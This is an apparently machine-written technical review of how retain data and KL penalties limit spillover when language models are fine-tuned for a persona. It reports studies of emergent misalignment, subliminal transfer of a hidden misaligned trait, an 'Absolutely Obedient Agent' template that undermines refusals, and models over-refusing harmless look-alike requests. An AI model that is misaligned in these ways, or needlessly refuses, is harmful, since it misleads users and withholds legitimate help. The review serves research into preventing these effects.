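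Yoon and colleagues found that data on related topics lost most of its advantage once they equalized the number of updates and compared the best result from each run. Shared topic was reported to matter most in an earlier benchmark, but the datasets in that benchmark differed in size, so the model received more updates from some than from others. On one test about Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text brought back about as much as passages about Harry Potter did.

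Wording may not be quite the right explanation. "When was Nelson Mandela born?" has the same grammar as the Rowling question, but it also asks for the same kind of fact. Chang and Lee found that these questions still had larger losses after paraphrasing, so part of the effect probably comes from the kind of question. Meaning matters too, as *Machine Unlearning Under Retain–Forget Entanglement* describes unintended damage to retained examples that are semantically close to the forgotten ones. Azarbal and colleagues' toy task used the same prompt templates throughout, so wording could not explain why negative emotions were harder to protect than foods.

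So a persona developer has reason to match both. If the developer trains a playful tutor on questions that begin "Explain how", some of the retain questions about medicines should begin that way too.

Protecting general knowledge seems to require much less variety in the retain data. An unlearning experiment in *RA²* (2026) used 25 to 500 distinct Wikipedia passages as retain data and kept the total number of presentations the same. The model scored 56.03 on MMLU with 25 passages and 56.56 with 500. Scores for the sizes in between ranged from 52.85 to 55.90 with no steady trend.

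### Matching the format of the training data

A retain set that protects refusals in one format may not protect them in another. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-2-7B-chat on the GSM8K mathematics problems and added 2,483 harmful requests with safe responses. Most of these requests were single-sentence commands.

The researchers tested the model on 400 direct commands and 100 requests that begin like a math problem. One starts with Billy working out how much beer to buy for a party and ends by asking how he should write a post inviting his friends to a drunk-driving competition. The table shows how often the model's responses received the maximum harm rating. Each row uses the same template for training and testing.

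| Template | Type of harmful request | Original model | Mathematics only | Mathematics and safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | Direct command | 2.75% | 11.00% | 0.25% |
| | Mathematics problem | 4% | 22% | 14% |
| Alpaca instructions | Direct command | 4.75% | 46.42% | 1.25% |
| | Mathematics problem | 4% | 41% | 13% |
| Chat with a safety system prompt | Direct command | 0.75% | 15.75% | 2.50% |
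| | Mathematics problem | 0% | 38% | 12% |

The safety examples nearly eliminated the damage for requests in the same style as the examples, but harmful responses remained well above their original level for requests in the style of the new task.

A system prompt that asked for safe answers did not prevent the damage when used in both training and testing. It worked much better when the researchers left it out of training and added it only afterwards. The model gave harmful responses to 1.83% of direct commands and 5% of the mathematics requests, even without safety examples. Its GSM8K score was 30.00%, compared with 33.51% when training also used the safety prompt.

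Part of the change therefore depended on the training template, much as the goblin habit depended on its training prompt when Zhao and colleagues anchored the default persona. A developer might protect refusals by training a persona under one prompt and deploying it under another, but the persona's tone may not carry over to the new prompt as well as arithmetic skill did.

Another option is to paraphrase the safety examples to match the format and style of the fine-tuning data, as Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) did with a language model in *Do as I do (Safely)*. In their experiments, ordinary task data did not make Llama-2 7B Chat more harmful, perhaps because they trained for one pass over the data and Lyu and colleagues trained for six. They therefore tested the method on harmless questions that they had reformatted to weaken the model's safety training. One template cast the model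 as an "Absolutely Obedient Agent", so training on it is roughly persona training with an adversarial purpose.

The clearest comparison used questions about everyday physical tasks in three such formats. After training without safety data, the model complied with 7.50% of one set of harmful requests and 54.00% of another. With ordinary safety examples added, the rates were 27.88% and 54.00%. With paraphrased safety examples, they were 0.00% and 4.00%. Accuracy on the physical tasks was 74.32% without safety data and 75.96% with the paraphrased examples.

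In most settings, the paraphrased examples kept harmful compliance below 5% even when they made up only 1% of the data. In the hardest setting, ordinary safety examples left it above 40% even when they made up half the data. The paraphrased examples usually led to more refusals of harmless questions such as "How do I shoot a photo?", though the rate stayed below the original model's 78%.

When a model learns several tasks at once, its safety data can cover each of them. *Multitask Mayhem* (2024) reports that a 5% share of safety examples spanning four kinds of task substantially reduced harmful answers and caused few false refusals.

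### Refusals, ordinary requests and look-alikes

The type of response in the retain data also matters. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 50 examples of one of four types: refusals of harmful requests, safe answers to harmful requests, needless refusals of harmless requests, or normal answers to harmless requests. Refusals of harmful requests reduced harmful output the most.

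Spreading the refusals across categories of harm helped further. On a scale from 0 (harmless) to 4, the average harm score was 2.37 without safety data, 1.48 with 150 randomly chosen safety examples, and 1.19 with 150 refusals spread evenly across the categories. The benefit of spreading them shrank as the set grew. With 1,000 examples, the score was 0.57 for random selection and 0.53 for an even spread. The paper does not specify whether its Llama 2 7B model had chat training. If it did not, the examples taught the model to refuse rather than preserving an existing habit.

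*GR-SAP* (2026) provides clearer evidence of preservation. Training on mathematics, common-sense reasoning or medical questions made several models less safe, and mixing in synthetic safety examples at a ratio of 0.1 greatly reduced the decline in safety.

Training on refusals can make a model refuse harmless requests too, though. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B first to write code, then to summarize German news, and then to answer science questions. In each stage they mixed 5,000 task examples with the same 500 retain examples, which consisted of 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests that looked harmful, with normal answers.

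One use of the retain examples was ordinary training on the supplied answers. The other was matching the original model's logits on the same text, which is closely related to the KL penalty. The table shows the average change in Mistral from the original model.

| Training on the retain examples | Harmful requests answered | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied answers | −51.1 points | +53.4 points |
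| Original model's logits | −5.4 points | +5.1 points |

Llama showed the same contrast. The researchers had kept only prompts to which the original model already responded appropriately, so the supplied answers agreed with it on when to refuse. Training on those answers still made the model far more cautious in general, while matching the original model's logits kept its behavior close to the original. A developer who is satisfied with the original model's refusals should match its logits rather than train on supplied answers.

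When the target trait is a form of caution, the retain data needs to protect normal answers to harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) examines this problem in ordinary safety training, where models learn to refuse harmful requests and then start refusing harmless ones that contain similar cues. Its experiments used cues extracted from the harmful training data to write 248 harmless requests. Adding these requests with normal answers limited needless refusals better than adding about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, which were not built around the cues that caused the refusals.

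General data can protect general skills. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) describes training models on 4,000 refusals mixed with 4,000 to 20,000 general examples. Larger amounts of general data preserved more of the models' skills but reduced the gain in safety.

To limit emergent misalignment, broad chat data seems a better choice than refusals, which made general answers less coherent in experiments by Kaczér and colleagues. They also note that their general examples reduced misalignment more than sound answers in the same field as the harmful data did in work by Wang and colleagues. The two studies used different models and data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

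### Similarity inside the model

Activations show more directly than subject, wording or format whether training on one prompt will affect another. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on harmful data, either risky financial advice or insecure code. They recorded activations at the last token of each test prompt before and after training, using 1,414 everyday questions for one model and 320 questions on harmful subjects for the other.

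The researchers found the 128 directions that best described the variation among the training prompts in the original model, then measured how much of each test prompt's activation lay along them. Test prompts with more overlap later shifted in ways that more closely resembled the training prompts' shifts. At the middle layer, the overlap explained about 84% of the variation in this resemblance, compared with 3% for random directions. It explained only 26% at the final layer, and 25% at the middle layer when the researchers averaged activations over the whole prompt.

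A similar shift in activations doesn't necessarily produce a similarly harmful answer. However, another version of *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports that the overlap could help explain which individual questions received misaligned answers. This agrees with Li, Dai and colleagues' finding that harm declines with distance from the training data. The activation results cover only three combinations of model, training data and test questions, all using Qwen models.

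A developer could use this measure to choose retain prompts. They would run the reference model on the persona prompts and on a large pool of candidate prompts where the trait should not appear, then keep the candidates that overlap most with the persona prompts. Unlike selection by loss gap, this requires only the reference model. None of these studies tested the idea, and the toy task suggests that the prompts with the most overlap would also be the hardest to protect.

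### Evidence by behavior

Few of these results come from persona training, so the table gives the kind of training behind each one.

| Behavior to protect | Retain data that protected it | Evidence | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Refusals across many kinds of harm, in the format of the training data | Pham and colleagues, ordinary instructions; Eiras and colleagues, manipulated task data | No test found in ordinary persona training |
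| Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Look-alike requests with normal answers, or the original model's logits | *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, safety training; Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, ordinary tasks | No test found for a cautious persona |
| Good conduct on general questions | Broad chat requests | Kaczér and colleagues, harmful advice and code | Narrow retain sets gave conflicting results; milder changes in values untested |
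| Factual accuracy | Similarly worded questions that ask for the same kind of fact | Chang and Lee, removal of facts | No test found in persona training |
| Resistance to sycophancy | Corrections of false claims on the same subject | Azarbal and colleagues, harmless arithmetic | One small model; little protection for distant subjects |
| Coherence | The reference model's own answers to broad requests | Kaczér and colleagues, harmful advice and code | No test found in ordinary persona training |
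| General skills | The model's own answers to general instructions | Shi and colleagues, new facts | No test found in persona training |
| Other personas | Default-persona answers, through replay or a KL penalty | Zhao and colleagues, goblins and reward hacking | Kept a new habit out of other personas; no test found of whether their own traits survive |

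## How anchoring strength trades against the target trait

A stronger KL penalty holds the model closer to its old behavior. When the penalty covers the trait prompts, it also holds back the trait, and the simplest case has an exact solution. At one position in a trait answer, let q be the distribution of next tokens in the persona data and p₀ the reference model's distribution. With forward KL, the part of the loss that depends on the trained model's distribution p is

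−Σ_v q(v) · log p(v) − λ · Σ_v p₀(v) · log p(v)

The first sum is the cross-entropy on the persona data, and the second is the penalty without its constant term. Together they equal 1 + λ times the cross-entropy against a mixture of q and p₀. Cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions match, so the best p is the mixture itself:

p(v) = (q(v) + λ · p₀(v)) / (1 + λ)

Suppose the data always show the trait and the reference model shows it 2% of the time. The trait rate that minimizes the combined loss is then 91% at λ = 0.1, 77% at 0.3 and 51% at 1. A developer who wants the trait in at least 80% of cases can set λ no higher than about 0.26. Longer training does not lift this limit, because the formula gives the rate at which the two loss terms balance.

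Anchoring can leave the trait at full strength if the penalty applies only to the retain prompts. A model that can distinguish these from the trait prompts could show the trait every time on the trait prompts and 2% of the time on the retain prompts, whatever the value of λ. If it cannot distinguish them, it shows the trait at the same rate on both. The loss is then the same as before, so λ = 0.3 again gives a rate of 77%, now on both kinds of prompt.

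Real models fall between these extremes because they use the same weights for both kinds of prompt. In the supervised tests by Zhao and colleagues, a system prompt marked when the model should show the new habit, and the penalty reduced learning of that habit little or not at all. Turner, Soligo and colleagues removed general misalignment while keeping the bad medical advice, even though the only cue was the subject of the question.

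### A sweep on harmful advice

Kaczér and colleagues applied the KL penalty on the training prompts, where the formula predicts that it weakens the target trait, and varied its weight λ. Their training data were deliberately harmful, so bad advice in the training field stands in for the target trait, and misaligned answers to general questions are the spillover. The table gives results for the 7B model trained on medical advice. The formula column assumes, as above, that every training example shows the trait and that the reference model shows it 2% of the time.

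| λ | Best rate by the formula | Misaligned, medical questions | Incoherent, medical questions | Misaligned, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 51.7% | 32.1% | 19.8% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 53.4% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0.03 | 97% | 52.5% | 20.0% | 10.3% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 35.8% | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.3 | 77% | 6.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 51% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Up to λ = 0.03, the penalty cuts general misalignment by almost half without reducing measured medical misalignment. Medical misalignment holds up partly because of the scoring, which cannot count an incoherent answer as misaligned. The penalty made many medical answers coherent, and some of those probably contained bad advice that the judge could now count. The share of medical answers that were either misaligned or incoherent fell steadily, from 83.8% without a penalty to 72.5% at λ = 0.03 and 39.3% at 0.1.

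In the other three datasets, spillover also falls before uptake. Each cell gives misaligned answers in the training field, then misaligned answers to general questions.

| Training data | λ = 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 51.6% / 4.0% | 52.5% / 1.1% | 50.2% / 0.5% | 25.7% / 0.4% | 7.5% / 0.0% | 5.7% / 0.0% |
| Legal advice | 22.7% / 25.3% | 22.1% / 23.5% | 19.6% / 18.4% | 9.2% / 3.0% | 0.6% / 0.0% | 0.1% / 0.2% |
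| Security advice | 16.8% / 26.3% | 16.7% / 19.6% | 15.1% / 13.8% | 6.6% / 2.0% | 3.5% / 0.1% | 2.7% / 0.0% |

Code is the easiest case. At λ = 0.03, the model kept 97% of its insecure coding and lost 87% of its general misalignment. Legal advice is the hardest, since the same penalty removed only about a quarter of the general misalignment and reduced uptake of the target trait by a seventh. Each figure comes from a single run. At λ = 0.1, the legal advice figures are 8.7% and 2.2% in the study's main comparison and 9.2% and 3.0% in the sweep, so differences of less than a percentage point mean little.

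### Why uptake falls faster than the formula

At λ = 0.3 the formula allows a rate of 77%, but the medical model kept only about an eighth of its original misalignment. The explanations below are inferences that the study did not test.

The formula describes one token, while the judge scores a whole answer. If bad advice requires eight independent choices, and each is made the harmful way 91% of the time, all eight are harmful in only 47% of answers. At 77% per choice, that falls to 13%. Real choices are not independent, because an answer that begins with bad advice is likely to continue with it, but some of this compounding must still occur. An answer that mixes good and bad advice may also score above the threshold of 30 and not count as misaligned.

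The formula also treats the model as able to set the probabilities at each position separately. In a real model, an adjustment that makes harmful advice more likely also changes the probabilities of ordinary words. The penalty includes all of these changes, even though only a few words in each answer make it harmful. Learning the trait therefore raises the penalty more than the formula predicts. Training also lasted only about 340 updates and may have ended before the two terms balanced.

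Finally, the effective penalty may have been stronger than the value of λ implies. The paper does not state the direction of the KL divergence or whether the software averages or sums it over tokens. Direction alone could not explain the gap, because reverse KL would still allow a rate of 32% at λ = 1, and the model reached only 0.8%.

Training on a harmless skill shows the same gap between per-token measures and whole results. In *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models on records of software agents fixing bugs, with a forward KL penalty on the same text. For one model, the loss on new records was 0.490 without the penalty and 0.531 with it. A third version, trained with tightly limited updates, barely moved from the reference model and had a loss of 0.742. By this measure, the penalized model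 had learned most of what the data offered, but it solved only 16 of 89 test problems, compared with 31 for the unpenalized model and 18 before training.

### Swapped operators and Faroese questions

Kaczér and colleagues' full results on a task with swapped operator symbols show that how much a penalty reduces accuracy depends on what the model has to unlearn. With plus and times swapped, for example, (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 equals 8 instead of 10. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers.

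| Meaning of the symbols | Before training | No penalty | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.82% | 37.00% | 48.20% |
| Plus and times swapped | 0.00% | 30.00% | 0.00% |
| Minus and division swapped as well | 1.00% | 34.30% | 1.00% |
| All four rotated | 0.00% | 37.68% | 0.00% |

The penalty prevented learning of the altered versions, leaving scores exactly where they were before training. The mixture formula does not predict this. A model at the formula's optimum would follow the new rule at about 91% of the positions where it matters, so it would get even 20 such positions in a row right 15% of the time.

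On the Faroese reading questions, the model again scored 0.00% before training, but the same penalty did not block learning. The model reached 44.55% with the penalty, higher than the 40.68% average of five further runs without one (standard deviation 0.71 points).

A developer therefore can't use a low starting score to predict whether a penalty will block learning. A more likely cause of blocked learning is a strong existing behavior that conflicts with the new one. The original model assigns almost all its probability to the usual meaning of a plus sign, but it probably had no strong competing answer on a Faroese passage. A playful tone may be closer to the Faroese case, since the original model can already write playfully when asked. A trait that contradicts trained behavior, such as giving blunt verdicts where the model always hedges, may be closer to the swapped operators. This remains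 a guess, because no sweep described here used ordinary persona training.

### Learning less or spreading less

Spillover may drop under anchoring only because the model has learned less of the target trait, a result a developer could also get by lowering the learning rate or stopping early. Showing that the anchor itself helps requires comparing the model's spillover with that of an unanchored model that has learned the trait to the same degree.

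Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regular relation that supplies such a baseline. They trained five open models on unsafe advice or on excessive agreement with users, each within one subject. They varied the learning rate, the number of passes, the amount of data and other settings, then measured how often each model showed the trait inside and outside the training subject. The two rates followed approximately

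Φ⁻¹(rate outside) = a + b · Φ⁻¹(rate inside)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and its inverse stretches the scale near 0 and 100% so that the points fall on a straight line. The constants a and b depend on the pair of subjects. With a = −0.5 and b = 0.6, chosen for illustration, a model with an inside rate of 90% has an outside rate of 61%. Weaker training that lowers the inside rate to 50% also lowers the outside rate to 31%, with a and b unchanged.

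For models trained on unsafe medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself advice, the fitted line explained 97% of the variation across models and settings. It was less reliable for a model left out of the fit, typically explaining 67% of the variation for unsafe advice and 94% for sycophancy, with errors of around 10 percentage points. OLMo-3-7B had a much flatter line than the other models for one pair of subjects.

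Common ways of restraining training mostly moved models down the line. Changing the weight decay, or training LoRA adapters of different ranks instead of all the weights, changed the slope by at most 0.13. Training only the last three layers had a larger effect. For medical advice and do-it-yourself questions, the slope was 0.37 with the last three layers and 0.63 with the first three. Mukherjee and colleagues also paired runs with nearly equal inside rates. Where those rates were at least 50%, training the last layers gave a lower outside rate in 94% of comparisons, by a median of 28 points. Sycophancy, however, spread to other subjects almost completely whichever layers were trained. Since sycophancy is closer to an ordinary character trait than dangerous advice is, a persona developer can't count on containing a trait by training only the last layers.

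An anchor helps only if it moves a model off the line, so that less of the trait spreads at the same uptake. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test a KL penalty, but the sweep by Kaczér and colleagues allows a rough check. At λ = 0.1, medical misalignment fell from 51.7% to 35.8%. A line with a slope of 1 predicts that general misalignment would then fall from 19.8% to about 10%, but it fell to 1.6%. For legal and security advice, the same line predicts 11% and 12%, but the observed rates were 3.0% and 2.0%. Mukherjee and colleagues quote slopes of 0.16 to 0.82 for unsafe advice when training can change every layer. Those flatter lines would predict smaller falls, so using a slope of 1 makes the check stricter.

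The penalty seems to have reduced how much the trained behavior spread to general answers, as well as how much the models learned. The advantage shrinks if incoherent answers count too. A line based on other models and test questions then predicts that 4.0% of the medical model's general answers would go wrong, and 2.1% did. For the security model, the predicted rate is 4.6% and the observed rate is 3.8%. Since the line comes from different models and questions, a proper test would instead train unpenalized models at several learning rates and compare them with penalized models that learned the target trait equally well.

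Changing only the learning-rate schedule has not avoided the tradeoff. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with 29 schedules. Some lowered the learning rate smoothly, some restarted it, and others raised and lowered it in cycles. They found no meaningful case in which one run fitted the training data at least as well as another and gave better-aligned answers to other questions. They tested one model on one dataset and used no KL penalty, so the result concerns schedules alone.

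Their search also shows that a small test set can easily make a run appear to avoid the trade-off. On the standard set of 24 questions, one run scored 16 to 17 points better on a 100-point scale than another with a higher training loss, even with 100 answers to each question. On sets of 200 and 320 questions, the largest such gap was between about 1.5 and 4 points.

### The same average penalty, applied differently

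The agent experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that a single λ for all text is too crude. They compared two fixed penalties with a method that sets the strength separately for each agent step. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B, where drift is the forward KL from the original model in nats per token. Of the four tests, only the one on bug fixing covers a skill the model was trained on. The others cover science questions, tool use and programming.

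| Training | Drift | Bugs fixed, of 89 | Science, of 198 | Tool use, of 200 | Programming, of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 54 | 151 | 111 | 60 |
| No penalty | 0.0732 | 59 | 133 | 100 | 48 |
| Fixed penalty | 0.0431 | 57 | 130 | 105 | 44 |
| Stronger fixed penalty (λ ≈ 1.9) | 0.0057 | 50 | 140 | 114 | 72 |
| Strength set for each step | 0.0080 | 59 | 150 | 111 | 61 |

The weaker fixed penalty cut drift by two fifths but preserved little. The stronger one protected the other skills much better, but the model ended up worse at fixing bugs than before training. The adaptive method had about the same average strength as the stronger penalty and avoided most of both losses, although it did worse on programming.

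The frozen reference model sets the anchoring strength by scoring each step twice, once normally and once with a hint that reveals the agent's next action. If the hint makes the recorded words much more probable, the words mostly follow from the decision, and training imitates them more strongly. If the hint barely raises their probability, the words are probably incidental, and the training target stays close to the reference distribution. A persona developer could try something similar by scoring each answer with and without the character description in the system prompt. The results come from two small models and few runs, none of which trained a persona.

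Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, restrict the penalty to one trait instead. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a hidden trait from seemingly unrelated data. A teacher model with a malicious system prompt wrote number sequences, and a Qwen model trained on them gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time. Ordinary KL penalties with λ from 0.5 to 5 lowered the rate from 26% to 4%, but they also reduced accuracy on the number task by up to 12 points.

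The targeted method measures how far the model has moved toward the trait, using a fixed set of test answers whose probabilities change when the reference model receives the malicious prompt. Movement within a narrow band isn't penalized, and the penalty for movement beyond it grows with the square of the excess. The method reduced misaligned answers to about 6.4% with no loss of accuracy. In the experiments on animal preferences, the loss of accuracy was similarly small for Qwen but about 4 points for Llama. The developer has to know which trait to guard against, so the method doesn't protect against unforeseen spillover.

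### Choosing λ

Harris, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* that developers usually set the KL coefficient by rule of thumb or by search. For reinforcement learning, they propose instead choosing the coefficient that gives the most reward per unit of detectable difference from the reference model. Supervised persona training has no reward, so developers still have to search.

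The search needs two sets of prompts that appear nowhere in training. One measures uptake of the trait on prompts where it belongs. The other measures retention and should include subjects and formats that the penalty doesn't cover, since low divergence on the penalized prompts shows only that the penalty worked on those prompts. Both sets need hundreds of different questions, because sampling more answers to the same few questions doesn't widen the range of prompts tested.

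The next step is training without a penalty, which shows the highest uptake and spillover to expect. Repeating this run with another random seed shows how much results vary by chance. A few more unpenalized runs, with lower learning rates or fewer steps, show what weaker training alone achieves. The penalty helps only if a penalized model has less spillover than these runs at the same uptake.

The sweep can start with widely spaced values, such as the 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 that Kaczér and colleagues used, followed by a finer search where uptake starts to fall. The best value depends on what the developer is willing to lose. Kaczér and colleagues settled on 0.1 because it removed more than 90% of general misalignment on medical advice and kept some of the trait. A developer who insisted on keeping 90% of the uptake would have chosen 0.03 from the same results and accepted six times as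 much general misalignment. It is safer to fix the minimum uptake before seeing the results, and to test the chosen model on fresh prompts, since the best result of several runs is usually partly due to luck.

Another option is to fix a divergence budget and let λ vary. The developer decides how far the model may move on the retain prompts, say D nats per answer. The training software then raises λ when the measured divergence exceeds D and lowers it when the divergence falls below D. Each budget corresponds to some value of λ, but the budget still specifies the same divergence when the learning rate or the amount of data changes.

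A small enough KL budget guarantees a limit on how common any behavior can become, including behaviors nobody thought to test. Sorting answers into those that show a behavior and those that do not cannot increase the KL divergence between two models. So if the forward KL over whole answers is at most 0.02 nats, a behavior found in 1% of the reference model's answers can appear in at most about 4.4% of the trained model's answers to the same prompts.

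But 0.02 nats over a 200-token answer is only 0.0001 nats per token. The weaker fixed penalty in the agent experiments left a drift more than 400 times as large, though on text from the training task rather than on retain prompts. Most practical divergence budgets will be too loose to guarantee anything, so developers have to test which divergence goes with acceptable behavior. Equal divergence doesn't ensure equal behavior either. In the agent experiments, the stronger fixed penalty produced less drift than the adaptive method but ten fewer correct answers on the science questions.

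A λ copied from another project can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. In the sweep on harmful advice, 0.3 nearly eliminated the trait, while in the number-sequence experiments 0.5 left most of the misalignment in place. The direction of the KL divergence is one reason. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026), for example, adds a reverse KL penalty to supervised training and calls its weight β. For the trait that the reference model shows 2% of the time, with the penalty on the trait prompts, the best rates are:

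| Weight | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 99.8% |
| 0.3 | 77% | 70% |
| 1 | 51% | 32% |

Reverse KL is the weaker restraint at 0.1 and the stronger one at 1, so there is no fixed conversion factor between the two. Whether the software averages or sums the penalty matters even more. If one program averages it over tokens and another sums it over a 200-token answer, the same λ is 200 times as strong in the second. Some papers also give the two terms weights that sum to 1. Li and colleagues gave the cross-entropy on the agent records a weight of 0.35 and the penalty 0.65, and the ratio of these weights is the λ of about 1.9.

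Even with identical software, the right anchoring strength depends on which prompts carry the penalty, how strongly the reference model favors the behavior that the trait replaces, and how long training runs. A developer who changes any of these should repeat at least a short sweep of anchoring strengths.

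## Anchoring in preference optimization and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning and preference optimization, which developers also use to shape character, usually have a built-in anchor, whereas supervised training has one only if the developer adds it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes a process that has changed little over the years, in which developers define a reward for the behavior they want and maximize it under a KL penalty. Some recent recipes drop the penalty. For example, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists settings for Group Sequence Policy Optimization with a penalty weight of zero.

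### The objective and its solution

In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, training adjusts the model's distribution p over whole answers to maximize

J(p) = average over training prompts x of [ Σ_y p(y | x) · r(x, y) − β · KL( p(· | x) ‖ p₀(· | x) ) ]

Here r is the reward, p₀ is the reference model's distribution and β is the anchoring strength. The penalty is a reverse KL. The best possible distribution has a simple form:

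p*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. We can check the solution by rewriting the formula as r = β · log(p*/p₀) + β · log Z and substituting it into the objective. For each prompt, this leaves β · log Z(x) − β · KL(p ‖ p*). The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when p equals p*.

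Dividing the probabilities of two answers a and b gives

p*(a)/p*(b) = p₀(a)/p₀(b) · exp( (r(a) − r(b))/β )

Two answers with equal rewards therefore keep the probability ratio they had under the reference model. A difference in reward multiplies that ratio by exp(difference/β), so a small accidental bonus can have a large effect. Suppose the reference model mentions goblins in one answer in a thousand, and the reward is 0.2 higher for answers that mention them. At β = 0.05, goblins would appear in about 5% of answers. With a bonus of 0.5, they would appear in about 96%.

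The next table shows the best rate for a trait that earns a reward of 1 when it appears and 0 otherwise.

| β | Trait in 2% of reference answers | Trait in 0.1% of reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.3 | 36.4% | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 75.2% | 12.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 95.7% |

The rate goes from low to nearly 100% within a narrow range of β, and a rarer trait needs a smaller β. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so the scale of the reward matters as much as β. Several of the experiments below use GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and normalizes their rewards within the group. This removes much of the effect of scale.

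Raising β weakens both the wanted and unwanted effects of a reward. Bhalla and colleagues show that if a reward combines several independent qualities, each adds its own term to the log-probability of an answer, and β divides all the terms equally. A stronger anchor on a reward for playfulness would therefore reduce both the goblins and the playfulness. They propose subtracting an estimate of the unwanted quality from the reward instead, which requires the developer to have identified that quality.

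The objective also has no term for prompts outside the training set, even though training can change the answers to those prompts through the shared weights. If a company trains a persona under one system prompt, the built-in penalty limits how far the model moves under that prompt but doesn't directly protect its default behavior.

### The anchor inside DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same solution without sampling answers during training or fitting a separate reward model. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻), and assumes that a judge prefers y⁺ with probability σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ is the logistic function. Rewriting the reward as β · log(p*/p₀) + β · log Z and taking the difference cancels Z, because both answers share a prompt. Putting the trained model p_θ in place of p* gives the loss

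L(θ) = −log σ( β · [ log( p_θ(y⁺ | x)/p₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( p_θ(y⁻ | x)/p₀(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

The quantity in square brackets, the margin, is the change in the chosen answer's log-probability since the start of training minus the change in the rejected answer's. At the start, the margin is zero and the loss is 0.69. To match a 95% preference, the margin has to reach about 29 nats at β = 0.1, but only 6 nats at β = 0.5. A larger β therefore keeps the model closer to the reference.

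This anchor is looser than an explicit penalty because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. A margin of 29 nats can arise when the chosen answer gains 10 nats and the rejected one loses 19, or when the chosen answer loses 10 and the rejected one loses 39. In the second case, probability has moved to answers that appear in neither column of the data.

One-sided data weaken the anchor further. If judges prefer the playful answer 95% of the time, the margin settles near 29 nats at β = 0.1. But in many persona datasets, the chosen answer always shows the trait and the rejected one never does. The loss then keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the value of β, so the final distance from the reference model depends on how long training runs.

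Bhalla and colleagues showed that this kind of training can instill a harmless trait with little data. They rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts in a supervised dataset to show a trait such as cheerfulness, formality or talk of goblins, then added pairs that favored the trait for 5% of the prompts in a DPO dataset. Llama-3.1-8B acquired every trait they tried. They substantially reduced the trait by subtracting a score for it from the reward, or by steering the model's activations toward it during training so that the weights would change less to produce it.

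### Open Character Training step by step

The most detailed public recipe for ordinary character training uses DPO followed by supervised training. Maiya and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B:

1. The researchers write the constitution. One statement for the humorous persona, for example, is that the assistant finds ways to bring levity to serious topics.
2. They write several prompts for each statement, and Llama 3.3 70B extends these into a longer, more varied list. They add the prompts from LIMA, a general instruction dataset.
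3. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers every prompt with the constitution in its system prompt. These are the chosen answers. The student model answers the same prompts without any constitution, and its answers are the rejected ones.
4. DPO trains a rank-64 LoRA adapter on these pairs with β = 0.1, using about 6 million tokens. The loss also includes a per-token KL penalty and, with a weight of 0.1, the cross-entropy on the chosen answers.
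5. The resulting model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character, in response to ten prompts such as a request for a biography of itself. It also writes 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself.
6. One pass of supervised training on these 12,000 transcripts, about 8 million tokens, trains another adapter. The researchers then merge the two adapters.

DPO's implicit anchor and the separate KL penalty both act in step 4. Maiya and colleagues say they added the penalty for stability, but they don't list its weight among the training settings. Their β is at the weak end of the usual range, which is 0.1 to 0.5 according to OpenRLHF's *Supervised & Preference Training (SFT / RM / DPO)*, the documentation for the software they adapted. They mention no KL penalty in their description of the supervised stage.

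The recipe contains no retain data, although the LIMA prompts look like retain prompts. Their chosen answers are the teacher's, written in character, and their rejected answers are the student's own. Replay would raise the probability of the student's answers, but DPO lowers it relative to the teacher's. This makes sense for a persona that should appear on every subject, but it means the general prompts help spread the trait.

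The transcripts in step 6 are self-generated, but unlike replay data, they come from a model that had already learned the persona, so training on them reinforces the new character. Maiya and colleagues tested this with conversations in which the original model wrote the first answer and a trained model continued. They then used a classifier to identify the persona from the continuation. For Qwen, the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.66 after DPO alone and 0.86 after both stages.

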